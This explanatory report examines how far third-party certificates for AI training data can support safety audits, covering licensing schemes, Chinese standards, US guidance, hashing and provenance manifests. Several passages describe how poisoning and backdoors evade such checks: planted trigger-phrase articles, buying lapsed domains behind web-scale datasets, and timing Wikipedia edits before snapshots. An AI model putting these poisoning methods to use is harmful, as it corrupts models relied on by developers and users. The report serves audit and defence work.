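# Third-Party Certification of AI Training Data as Evidence for Safety Audits

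## What a dataset certificate states and what a safety audit asks

In training-data certification, an outside party vouches for a dataset that will be used to train an AI model. These are mostly large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Much of what such a model can do, and some of what it does wrong, comes from that text. Developers gather some of it from the web, license some from publishers, and buy some from firms that write examples to order. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) sorts the people and companies along this supply chain into six groups, from bloggers and web-crawl organisations to data marketplaces and outside evaluators.

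Four roles are enough to explain how a certificate is used. The supplier provides the data, the certifier vouches for it, the developer trains the model, and the auditor judges whether the model is safe. A developer that crawls the web itself is also the supplier of the data it collects.

### How a certificate travels

A dataset certificate is a statement, signed by a party other than the supplier or the developer, that a dataset has specified properties. This definition excludes much of what people call certification. For example, *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, urges buyers to consider requiring dataset and model providers to formally certify that their systems are free from "known compromised data". Providers make this certification themselves, and it covers only the compromises they know about, so a provider that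 has never checked for any can sign it honestly.

Most certificates draw on provenance, the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* (2025) uses a wider definition that also includes access controls and patterns of use. Many certificates also contain a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, which will differ if even one character has changed.

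Suppose a company that owns a newspaper archive offers 5 million articles for training. A certifier checks a sample of the articles against the company's contracts with the newspapers, computes a hash of the archive file, and signs a certificate stating that the owners of the articles in that file have licensed them for AI training. The company sends the file and certificate to a developer, who confirms that the hash matches, pays, and trains a model on the archive and a great deal of other text. Eight months later, an auditor asks what went into the model, and the developer hands over the certificate. The signature is valid and the certifier did the work described. The auditor, who has probably never seen any of the articles, has to decide how strong the certificate is as evidence of safety.

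That archive is part of an invented example corpus, which the worked examples use from here on. The corpus has 260 million documents for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. Each document has about 1,000 tokens, for a total of about 260 billion. A web crawl supplied 255 million of the documents, and the licensed archive supplied the other 5 million, or 1.9%. The developer uses them to train a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is about 20 tokens per parameter. The developer then fine-tunes the model, in a short second stage that shapes how it responds, on 50,000 purchased examples, or one for every 5,200 pretraining documents.

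### Why anyone needs a go-between

Certificates would matter much less if developers published their training data for auditors to inspect, but most don't. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure indicators. The average was just under 41, down from 58 the year before, though some of that fall may come from harder indicators, since 55 of them were new. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported scores on. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose much more if it wants to.

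Disclosure laws have not changed this much. Orr (2026) explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that California has required a "high-level summary" of training data since January 2026, and that the European Union requires a summary too. OpenAI's Californian disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Nobody could use that list to look for a planted document. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to stay vague. xAI has challenged the Californian law, saying it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal court declined to uphold the challenge in March, and xAI is appealing.

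Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Training sets contain personal information and commercial know-how, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders need experts to interpret much of this material anyway. It proposes giving a third party deep, secure access to the material so that it can report its conclusions while keeping the material private. *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (Matulionyte, 2026) similarly argues that a certifying body under a duty of confidentiality, like the US Food and Drug Administration, can examine a dataset without exposing trade secrets. Suppliers' voluntary documentation is a weak substitute. *The Operationalization Gap* (Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues, 2026) audited 29,000 dataset descriptions in open repositories and concluded that they do not reliably provide the evidence needed for accountability.

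Certification can also save auditors time. At thirty seconds an article, reading the licensed archive alone would take about 42,000 hours, or some twenty working years. Software can scan text far faster, but it cannot interview a supplier or review its contracts and delivery logs. If ten developers each buy from the same twenty suppliers, auditors working separately would have to do 200 supplier inspections, while certifiers could do 20 and let every buyer reuse the results. A supplier can also more easily open its records to one certifier than to ten auditors. Demand for audits is growing. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 account by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, reports that a new Illinois law requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

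Hausenloy and colleagues propose a more direct approach, in which developers above a certain threshold would have to disclose their pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to an outside evaluator. The evaluator would see the data itself but would still have to trust suppliers' accounts of its origin or check them, so certifiers would keep some of their work.

### The three safety questions

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Three questions matter most for a safety auditor looking at training data.

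*Was the data poisoned?* Data poisoning means planting training examples so that a model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. The hardest kind to catch is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, someone could plant programming pages in the web crawl in which an odd phrase always comes just before code that skips the password check. A model that learns the pattern could write sound code in every test that lacks the phrase. Testing the finished model may therefore reveal nothing, so the auditor has a reason to examine the data.

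Safety auditors need to know whether the training data contained test questions or answers, because this contamination inflates test scores. Suppose a model would refuse 70% of the 200 harmful requests in a test if it had never seen them. If 50 of those requests were in its fine-tuning data with refusals attached, and the model memorised them, it will refuse all 50 plus 70% of the other 150, or 155 in total. The auditor will record a refusal rate of 77.5% and overestimate how often the model refuses harmful requests it wasn't trained on.

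Safety auditors need to know whether the model was trained on the certified data and nothing else, because the model is what people use. Clean data gives no assurance if the developer added a second, unexamined dataset before release.

### Four links from the certificate to the model

An auditor needs four inferences to get from a dataset certificate, which is a signed statement about some files, to a conclusion about a model. The certificate answers the auditor's questions only if all four hold.

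1. **Identity.** The certificate identifies exactly which files it covers.
2. **Origin.** The statements about where those files came from are true.
3. **Content.** Someone examined the files for the hazard in question.
4. **Training.** The developer trained the model on those files and on nothing undeclared.

Identity is the link that cryptography handles best. *TAIBOM* (2025), for instance, describes signed and versioned dataset declarations that a buyer can check against a hash. It also lists this check as a way of detecting poisoning, but the check detects only poison added after the certifier computed the hash. If a planted article was already in the newspaper archive by then, the hash covers it too, and a match confirms that the article is still there.

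A signature shows who made a statement about the data's origin, but not whether the statement is true. For example, a supplier might declare that newspaper staff wrote all 5 million items in a dataset when 300,000 are reader comments that anyone could have posted. An auditor worried about poisoning would need to know that. Honest mistakes are also common. MIT Sloan reports that researchers who audited more than 1,800 text datasets found error rates above 50% in how their licences were categorised.

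A certificate supports a claim about a dataset's content only if the examination tested for the hazard in question. *SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates for datasets of computer code. Each certificate covers one property of one version of a dataset and records how many items the checkers sampled and how many failed. The paper's example covers "buildability", whether the code builds, and records 7 failures in 2,500 items. That certificate gives an auditor evidence about whether the code builds, but none about backdoors. The provenance-based design in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) has the same limit, and the paper acknowledges that subtle backdoors may need task-specific validation.

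For the training link, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes provenance, which can establish which datasets were eligible for use, from a proof about the training run, which can establish which batches of data the developer used. *AIBoMGen* (2026) instead has a neutral platform record the input files during training, so that nobody has to rely on the developer's report. Either method could show that a particular run used the archive. Showing that no other run contributed to the model is harder, because the auditor must rule out runs that nobody has disclosed. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and consider it the core difficulty of audits at high levels of assurance. They write that the two highest of their four levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

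The audit questions do not all depend on the same links. Whether the model was trained on any other data depends only on identity and training. Questions about poisoning and leakage depend on all four links, because an examiner can use an accurate account of origin to decide what to check, such as which pages strangers could edit or whether the crawler visited a site that hosts test answers. An auditor who gives each link a 90% chance of holding, and treats the four as independent, should put the chance that all of them hold at about 66%. Even if all four hold, the examiner can miss poisoning or leakage.

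### How far a licence check reaches

In the copyright debate, certifying a dataset means confirming that the developer or supplier has cleared the rights to everything in it. Matulionyte discusses certification in this sense. Such certification falls within the origin link because the certifier establishes who owns the text and whether the owner agreed to its use in training. The certifier also collects contracts, names and dates, which an auditor can use later to find out who handled the data.

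But a licence check does not complete even the origin link, because permission to use a text doesn't show how the text came to be written. Suppose an attacker freelances for one of the newspapers and files a hundred articles that contain a trigger phrase. The attacker signs over the copyright, and the newspaper licenses the articles to the archive, all under valid contracts. The licence check correctly passes, but the data is poisoned. Data can also fail the check without being poisoned. A pirated novel is a serious copyright problem, but it probably contains no backdoor trigger. Licensing doesn't rule out leakage either, since a publisher can license a book of exam questions.

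The check does not cover the other three links. The certifier in the newspaper case also computed a hash, which secures identity, but that was a separate step. A certifier could clear the rights to "the archive" without recording which version. Reading contracts does not involve searching articles for triggers or test questions. The certifier also signed before the developer had trained anything.

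Licence certification is also least feasible for the data an auditor has most reason to worry about. Matulionyte thinks it workable for small or simple datasets whose owners have clearly granted a licence, but essentially impossible for collections of billions of items, most of which probably carry no licensing information. In the example corpus, the archive is easy to certify, but it makes up only 1.9% of the pretraining documents. The other 98.1% came from the open web, where anyone can publish a page, and the NSA and its partners warn against simply assuming that such data is free of malicious content. The 50,000 purchased fine-tuning examples may be easier to certify, since one contract might cover them all. A person could read them all in about 420 hours, at thirty seconds each, but a licence check gives nobody a reason to do so.

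## Who certifies training data and what they check

Developers can give an auditor several kinds of certificate, rating or label for training data, and the auditor can't always tell from the name what the certifier examined. Some certifiers examine how a supplier runs its business, while others examine a particular dataset or the licences behind a particular model. Metadata standards give suppliers a common form for describing their data and involve no examination. None of the published criteria described below requires a certifier to look for poisoning or contamination, although one Chinese standard lists poisoning as an optional item.

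### Certificates for the supplier's management system

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. To be certified, a company shows its procedures and records to an outside audit firm, which compares them with the standard.

Five of the standard's controls deal with data. Schellman's *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001 and ISO 9001 Can Help* (2024), a guide from one such audit firm, reproduces them. The company must document how it manages development data, how it acquires and selects it, what quality it requires, how it records provenance, and how it prepares the data for use. It must also ensure that its data meet the quality requirements, but it writes those itself. The owner of the newspaper archive could require every article to be complete, dated and free of formatting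 errors, check all 5 million, and satisfy the control without searching for planted text. Schellman mentions poisoning checks only as an example of a quality check a company might perform, and its list includes nothing about leaked test questions. The provenance control is more useful to a safety auditor, because a certified company should have records of where its data came from, which the auditor can ask to see.

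Suppliers use these certificates to sell data. Defined.ai's *AI Governance*, a web page from a company that sells datasets and labelling services, has the slogan "Certified Data for Safer AI Workflows". The company holds certificates for ISO 42001 and two similar standards on information security and privacy. All three cover its management systems rather than its data, so the slogan overstates what the audit firms certified. Defined.ai also says it documents consent, origin and bias assessments for every dataset. An auditor would learn much more from those documents than from the certificates.

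A separate series, ISO/IEC 5259, deals with the quality of data for machine learning. Its first part covers concepts such as provenance (ISO, 2025), and other parts cover quality measures, management requirements and governance. The governance part explains how an organisation's leaders should oversee data quality, but ISO states that this part defines no specific management or process requirements. An auditor who sees "ISO 5259" in a supplier's brochure should therefore ask which part the supplier means. The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI, 2026) helps organisations put ISO and other standards into practice. It lists deliberate poisoning as one of fifteen common causes of poor data, along with outdated systems and data-entry mistakes. The institute adds that following the guidebook does not guarantee any certification.

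### A certificate for a model's licences

For its *Licensed Model Certification* of generative AI models, Fairly Trained mainly checks whether the developer had the right to use its training data. All of the data must be in the public domain worldwide, carry a suitable open licence, belong to the developer, or be provided under a contract with someone entitled to offer it for training. A licence from an intermediary such as a record label counts. The same rules apply to any outside model that the developer builds on or uses to generate synthetic data. The developer must also have robust processes for checking its suppliers' rights and for recording which data it used in each training run.

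The developer submits its evidence in writing to Fairly Trained, which reviews it, may ask for more information, and repeats the evaluation every year. A company with annual revenue above $10 million pays $500 to submit and $6,000 a year for the certificate. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year's fees would pay for about 32 hours of work, which is enough time to read a submission closely but not to examine a large dataset. The requirements contain nothing about poisoning or contamination.

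The record-keeping requirement provides some evidence about whether the developer trained the model on anything else, since a certifier can ask about the records for each run. But the developer writes those records and could leave a run out. The model trained on the example corpus probably couldn't qualify in any case, because the developer has no contract or open licence for much of the web crawl.

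### A letter grade for a dataset

Bohacek and Vilanova Echavarri (2025), in *Compliance Rating Scheme*, propose grading datasets from A to G on six criteria:

1. The dataset's makers explain how they sourced, filtered and processed the data, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it.
2. The dataset's terms of use respect the licence of every item in it.
3. The makers flag any item whose provenance metadata is inconclusive.
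4. Authors who never gave consent can ask the makers to remove their work.
5. A dated log lists every change to the items or their labels.
6. Each item's provenance metadata includes the dataset source and the retention period.

A dataset starts at G and rises one letter for each of the six criteria it meets. The letter doesn't show which criteria the dataset met, so an auditor needs the itemised result. For example, a D means that the dataset met three criteria, which could be any of 20 combinations.

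Bohacek and Vilanova Echavarri also wrote software, DatasetSentinel, that works out the grade. It checks the second, third and sixth criteria by reading the provenance metadata attached to each file under C2PA, an industry standard for signed media metadata. A single failing file fails the whole dataset on that criterion. It checks the other criteria by inspecting the dataset's download page, with help from a language model if the page has no standard layout, and the user can overrule the result. The researchers graded four public datasets. A set of 39,070 bird photographs got a C, and a set of AI-generated videos of people doing things around the house got a B. MS COCO, a widely used collection of more than 300,000 images from Flickr, got an F, partly because it includes some images against the terms of their licences. A set of 300 TikTok dance videos met no criterion and got a G.

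No criterion covers poisoning or contamination. An attacker could contribute 300 properly licensed images that contain a backdoor trigger, and a dataset with an A would keep its A. The change log might later help an investigator determine when the images were added, but only if someone already suspected them.

Most media online still lacks provenance metadata, which limits the scheme in practice. DatasetSentinel also handles only images, video, audio and 3D objects, so it couldn't grade the text in the example corpus. Anyone can run the software, including the dataset's maker, so an auditor should treat the grade as a dataset certificate only if an independent party ran the software and signed the result.

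### A common form that certifies nothing

The Data & Trust Alliance, an industry group, has published standard metadata fields for describing where a dataset came from, how its makers created it and whether a buyer can legally use it. OASIS, a standards organisation, formed a committee in 2025 to develop the fields into a formal standard. OASIS's *Call for Participation* lists Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Red Hat and the NSA among the backers. The committee's page distinguishes the fields from C2PA, which it describes as focused on images, and from AI bills of materials, which list a system's components for security purposes.

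The supplier fills in the fields, and nobody is required to check the answers. The committee plans to advise on software that validates metadata, but software can more easily confirm that a field contains a date than that the date is right. The charter also excludes tags for misinformation and disinformation and leaves those judgements to whoever uses the data. A planted document would therefore carry no warning unless the supplier had found it and chosen to mention it elsewhere.

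A common form still saves work. The charter cites tests at IBM in which the fields cut the time needed to clear third-party data for use by 58%. A safety auditor comparing twenty suppliers would also save time, because all of them would have answered the same questions.

### How a data exchange works

A data exchange is a marketplace where organisations buy and sell data under shared rules. China has built them on a national scale, with state backing, since the first one opened in Guiyang in the mid-2010s. The main elements of a sale appear in U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People’s Republic of Data* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, and in an article by Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*. Exchanges differ, although 24 of them agreed in 2024 to align their naming, transaction and security rules. If the newspaper company sold its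 archive through one, the sale would go roughly like this:

1. The company and the buyer register, and the exchange verifies who they are. A buyer typically has to be a corporate entity with a named legal representative.
2. Outside firms that work with the exchange clean and package the archive and estimate its value.
3. Other outside firms review whether the sale complies with the law. If the archive held data that the state classes as "important", the Shanghai exchange's guidelines would also require a security assessment and a regulator's consent.
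4. The exchange lists the archive, so that buyers can compare it with rival datasets.
5. A buyer agrees terms with the company, and the exchange logs the transaction and keeps an audit trail.
6. The company delivers the data, either as a fixed copy or through an API, a connection that lets the buyer's software request records when it needs them.

Trial rules from July 2026 add a way to register rights in data. Authorised reviewers examine how a company collected or processed its data and can then affirm the company's right to hold, use and manage it.

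The exchange's log is useful to an auditor because it shows who sold what, and when, and comes from someone other than the buyer or seller. The compliance review also has an outside examiner, but that examiner's job is to decide whether the sale is lawful, and neither account of the process includes a search for planted text or test questions. If the data is delivered as a fixed copy, a certifier can compute its hash. An API may return different records next month, so a certificate for the archive as listed might not cover what the buyer received.

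Exchanges also handled or registered only around 20% of transactions in 2024, up from under 5% in 2021, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Most of the rest take place under private agreements. The Commission reports that listed datasets are often duplicates or of low quality, and that private technology companies don't want to share data that gives them a competitive advantage. Some companies may also stay away because, as Hoffman notes, the law requires exchanges to hand data to the security services on demand.

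### The 2026 plan and China's "high-quality datasets"

In June 2026 China's National Data Administration issued a plan to increase the supply of what it calls high-quality datasets for AI. The plan covers 19 sectors, including healthcare and public security, and provides for oversight of each dataset from collection through labelling and quality inspection to audit. It encourages suppliers to list their datasets on exchanges and to sell access through APIs instead of fixed copies. A new National Dataset Management Service Platform, on trial since April, lets suppliers publish and evaluate datasets, users search them, and officials monitor progress. The plan's April draft appears in translation in *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The draft sets a deadline of the end of 2028 for having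 datasets in key fields that have been proven in use.

According to Hoffman, technical standards from August 2025 define a high-quality dataset as one that developers can use directly for training and that improves a model's performance. Evaluators measure accuracy, completeness, timeliness and consistency, and the data must contain nothing that violates "socialist core values". It is less clear who the evaluators are. Suppliers can use the evaluation functions on the national platform, and *国家数据标准体系建设指南*, a government guide to building a system of data standards, sets a goal of fostering third-party evaluators by the end of 2026.

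China had more than 35,000 of these datasets in June 2025 and around 120,000 by the end of June 2026 (the latter figure is from Gov.cn's *China Builds Around 120,000 High-quality Datasets*, 2026). That is an increase of roughly 230 datasets a day, so it's unlikely that anyone read more than a small sample of most of them.

Grading data by how much it improves a model can reward contamination. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of 1,000 questions. Evaluators train it further on a new dataset, which happens to contain 100 of those questions with their answers, and then repeat the test. If the model memorises the 100 answers and learns nothing else, it will get those right plus 60% of the other 900, for a total of 640. The dataset gets credit for a four-point improvement that comes entirely from leaked answers. The evaluators could avoid this by comparing the dataset with the test first, but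 Hoffman doesn't list this among the criteria.

### China's national standard for training data

The most detailed requirements are in a Chinese national standard, GB/T 45652-2025, *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft it, along with universities and government institutes. It applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public, and the "T" in its number means it is recommended, not compulsory. Companies can assess themselves against the standard, and third parties can also assess them. Only a third party's signed assessment would count as a dataset certificate, so an auditor should first ask who did the assessment.

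*Source records.* For data from a website, the developer must record the web address. For data from an outside organisation or individual, it must record the names of the dataset and its source, and keep the contract, licence or other authorisation. For data from its own users, it must record their permission, the service they used and their user IDs. The developer must also review any promises and supporting documents that a seller provides. An assessor then draws at least 1,000 processed items for each type of source and checks that their metadata includes the source details. These records would help an auditor with the origin link. The standard also requires the developer to keep training batches separate and labelled, which makes the contents of a declared training run easier to trace.

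Each type of data, such as images, code or text in one language, must come from at least two sources, and each source must supply at least 1% of that type. If the example corpus is all in English and the whole web crawl counts as one source, the corpus passes, with 98.1% from the crawl and 1.9% from the newspaper archive. But the standard also refers to websites as sources. If every website counts separately, each would have to supply 2.6 million documents, and nearly all would fall short. The rule also covers fine-tuning data, so a developer that bought all 50,000 examples from one firm would need a second supplier for at least 500 of them. The developer might be exempt, however, because the passing criterion refers only to open-source datasets. Under any interpretation, the rule gives little protection against poisoning, because one supplier can still provide 99% of the data.

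*Limits on listed risks.* Developers must assess each source they collect data from and reject any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "undesirable". They must then filter all training data before using it. The assessor tests the filtered data in two ways. People read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software such as keyword filters and classifiers scans at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of the scanned data must be free of those risks.

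In the example corpus, the 4,000 sampled documents are one in every 65,000. One person could read them in about 33 hours at thirty seconds each, and the corpus could pass even if 160 of them were bad. The software would scan 26 million documents, and the corpus could pass with up to 520,000 of them containing a listed risk. These thresholds make sense for limiting the overall amount of objectionable text. They are less suited to detecting poisoning, which may take only a few planted documents, none of which has to look objectionable.

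The 29 risks come from a companion standard and include political content. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the 2024 draft of GB/T 45652, explains that "safety" there covers physical safety and disinformation, but also the censorship of material that criticises Communist Party rule or presents China in an unflattering light. If 6% of the articles in the newspaper archive criticised the Party, it could exceed the 5% limit without containing anything dangerous. An auditor outside China would need the results for each risk to learn much from a pass or a fail. In its notes on the companion standard, CSET also questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the intense competition among Chinese AI companies.

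The standard describes two kinds of data poisoning. In one, an attacker adds large amounts of mislabelled or irrelevant data to make the model worse in general. In the other, the attacker adds examples with particular features so that the model gives wrong outputs on particular inputs, which is close to a backdoor. The standard recommends that developers test for both and repair or remove any poisoned data they find. However, while eleven of the fifteen general items in the assessment are compulsory, poisoning is one of the four optional ones, so a developer can skip it and still conform.

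Even an assessor who includes the item doesn't have to search the data. The prescribed method is to check the system's logs for signs that the developer found and dealt with poisoned data. A developer with a weak detector may have missed the poisoned data and so logged nothing. The sample of 4,000 items is unlikely to make up for this, because the readers are looking for listed risks and a sample that small would almost certainly miss a few hundred planted documents. The standard has no item on leaked test questions.

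### The schemes compared

The last two columns below show whether the published criteria or reported procedures require a check, which a conscientious certifier may of course exceed.

| Scheme | What it covers | Evidence | Who examines it | Poisoning | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system | Procedures and records | Outside audit firm | Only if the company's own rules include it | Only if the company's own rules include it |
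| Fairly Trained | The licensing of a model's training data | Written submission | Fairly Trained | No | No |
| Compliance Rating Scheme | A dataset | Item metadata and download page | Whoever runs the software | No | No |
| Data & Trust Alliance and OASIS fields | Nothing | The supplier's own entries | Nobody | No | No |
| China's data exchanges | A sale and its legality | Registration details and information about the data | The exchange and outside reviewers | None reported | None reported |
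| China's high-quality dataset evaluation | A dataset | The dataset and its test results | Suppliers, with third-party evaluators planned | None reported | None reported |
| GB/T 45652-2025 | A dataset and how the developer handles it | Source records, contracts, logs and data samples | The developer or a third party | Optional, from logs | No |

### What US agencies and their partners want suppliers to certify

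The joint guidance on AI data security from the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their partners directly addresses poisoning. It advises organisations that use AI but does not create a certification scheme. CISA's announcement of 22 May 2025, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, recommends the guidance to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

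The guidance advises demanding certification that systems are free from known compromised data. It makes a stronger request of curators, the people who compile and publish datasets, asking them to certify "to the best of their ability" that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. It also asks developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on, to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data and to give assurances about where the data came from.

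The request to curators is stronger because it implies that they should look for poison, but "best of their ability" sets no minimum for how thoroughly they must look. The owner of the newspaper archive might search for a dozen suspicious phrases, find none and sign in good faith, even though the freelancer's hundred articles contain a phrase the owner didn't search for.

The agencies accept that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering out malicious data, and call the work a "best-effort endeavor". They write that curators and model developers should ideally attest to the filtering methods they used and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. That evidence would be more useful to an auditor than any of the certificates in the table. Suppose a supplier hides 1,000 poisoned articles of its own in a copy of the archive, runs its filter and catches 940. The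 auditor then knows that the filter works well on poison of that kind, and can ask how similar a real attacker's articles would be. Because the supplier would be testing its own filter, the auditor should want an outside certifier to choose the poisoned articles and repeat the test.

To prevent contamination, the guidance advises organisations to divide their data into training, development and evaluation sets that don't overlap. This protects tests that an organisation builds from its own data. A crawler can still collect a public test's questions from a website, and the agencies don't ask suppliers to certify that their data excludes such questions.

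The agencies are strictest about web crawls, which have no trusted curator who could sign for them. They advise organisations without the resources to check such data not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. If the developer of the example corpus lacked those resources, following the advice would mean giving up 98.1% of its pretraining documents.

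## Fixing exactly which files were certified

The certifier of the newspaper archive identified it with a single hash. That works only if the developer trains on the file exactly as it arrived, which developers rarely do. If the developer removes one duplicate article, the hash no longer matches, and an auditor can't tell from the mismatch whether someone removed a duplicate or added a hundred poisoned articles. A certificate with no hash is worse, because the supplier can alter the archive and keep showing buyers the same certificate.

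### Datasets that change after review

Many large image datasets consist only of web addresses and captions, because distributing copies of the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each developer downloads the images separately, so a certifier could review every image in January and a developer could download different ones from the same addresses in June.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could have exploited this. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, it lapses, and anyone can then buy it and choose what appears at its old addresses. The researchers looked up the domains behind ten published datasets and calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, and earlier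 experiments had often poisoned a model with the same share or less. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of any of the ten datasets, and 0.79% of the most exposed one. The researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind.

Their remedy was to publish a hash of each image beside its address, so that a developer's software can recompute the hash and discard any image that doesn't match. Two of the ten datasets already included hashes, but most of the popular scripts for downloading them didn't check them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began publishing hashes, and the team added an option to check hashes to the most widely used download tool.

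Rejecting every file whose hash has changed throws away a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues had an original 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million images and downloaded it again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress images, which changes the hash. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same through small changes, would keep more of the images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match an original image's perceptual hash.

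A supplier that keeps its own copies avoids this loss. The developer of the example corpus ran the web crawl itself and stored the text, so it can hash the 255 million pages as crawled, even if the websites later change or go offline.

Those hashes would also cover anything an attacker had planted before the crawl. The same researchers studied Wikipedia, which publishes periodic downloadable snapshots of its articles. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently, and a hash of the snapshot would cover it too. The researchers estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, ignoring obstacles such as limits on how fast one person can edit. They suggested delaying each snapshot's release and first applying trusted moderators' corrections. They estimated that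 waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%.

### Hashing 260 million documents

A certifier can use a structure called a Merkle tree to identify all the documents in a corpus with a single short value. The procedure has five steps.

1. *Hash each document.* SHA-256, the function that Carlini and colleagues recommended, produces a 32-byte hash from a document of any length.
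2. *Combine the hashes.* The certifier joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which turns 260 million hashes into 130 million. Repeating this eventually leaves a single hash, the root.
3. *Sign the root.* The certificate contains the root, the date and whatever the certifier is vouching for.
4. *Log it.* The certifier enters the signed root in a public log that anyone can read and nobody can alter unnoticed.
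5. *Check a document against it.* The supplier gives the auditor a document and the few hashes needed to recompute the root.

For four articles, A, B, C and D, the certifier hashes each one, then combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another. Hashing these two together gives the root. To prove that C belongs, the supplier sends C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, combines that with the hash for A and B, and compares the result with the signed root. If anyone has changed a character in C, the result won't match the root. The proof holds as long as nobody can construct a different document with the same hash, which SHA-256 is designed to prevent.

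Four documents need two extra hashes, and each doubling of the corpus adds one more. Since 27 hashes cover only 134 million documents and 28 cover 268 million, a proof for one document in the example corpus takes 28 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 896 bytes. If a token averages four bytes, the proof is less than a quarter of the document's length. The auditor doesn't need to see any of the other 259,999,999 documents, which matters if the supplier wants to keep them private.

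The corpus is about a terabyte of text. One processor core would hash it in about 35 minutes, assuming a rate of 500 megabytes a second. The certifier should also keep the full list of document hashes, which takes up 8.3 gigabytes, because later checks may need it.

The log prevents a fraud that a signature alone would allow. A dishonest supplier could persuade a careless certifier to sign the roots of two versions of a dataset, then show an auditor the clean version and sell developers the other. If the auditor and the developers accept only a root that appears in the log, and all look up the same entry, they will know that they have the same dataset. Carlini and colleagues proposed such public records for web-scale datasets, modelled on the existing logs for website security certificates. A log entry also fixes the date by which the dataset existed in that form.

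### What a C2PA manifest adds

A root identifies documents but does not record where they came from. That information belongs in a manifest, which lists a dataset's files with their hashes and provenance fields. C2PA, the media standard that DatasetSentinel relies on, has its own signed manifest format. A C2PA manifest contains statements about a file, such as its type, and a signed claim that ties those statements to the file's hash. It also lists the file's ingredients, which are the other files used to make it. Each ingredient can have its own manifest, so an auditor can trace an edited photograph back to the original.

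C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the format to datasets and models. A dataset stored as one file needs one manifest. For a dataset of many files, a top-level manifest lists each file's address and hash, with separate lists for the parts used in training and testing. A text dataset can't contain its own manifest the way a photograph can, so its manifest goes in a separate "sidecar" file.

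These lists are flat, which makes them awkward for a corpus as large as the example. A list with an entry for every document would exceed 8.3 gigabytes. If the developer packed 100,000 documents into each file, the list would have only 2,600 entries, but an auditor would have to obtain and hash a 400-megabyte file to check one document.

A model's manifest can name its training dataset as an ingredient. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, so the developer in the example would list the 13-billion-parameter base model and the 50,000 purchased examples. C2PA recommends the same for checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during training. But the developer writes the list and can leave an ingredient out. A hash in a manifest is also useless until somebody recomputes it. C2PA's sample manifest gives the same hash for a model's structure, its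 parameters and its training data, which can't be right for three different files and is presumably a placeholder.

Manifests also get lost. Software that resizes a photograph may discard the manifest inside it, and a crawler that extracts the text of a web page usually keeps little else. Sidecar files are lost when someone copies a dataset without them. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2026) reports that image datasets with any provenance information usually keep it in a separate file, and that details such as camera settings and processing steps disappear as a result.

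An attacker can hide a picture's origin by deleting its manifest. A file without a manifest doesn't fail the check, because there is nothing to check, and a missing manifest isn't suspicious in itself, since most files never had one. An auditor with the certifier's list of hashes can still recognise a text document that has lost its sidecar file by hashing the text and looking up the result. This won't work for a photograph that had its manifest embedded in it, because removing the manifest changes the file's hash.

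### The Nikon certificates

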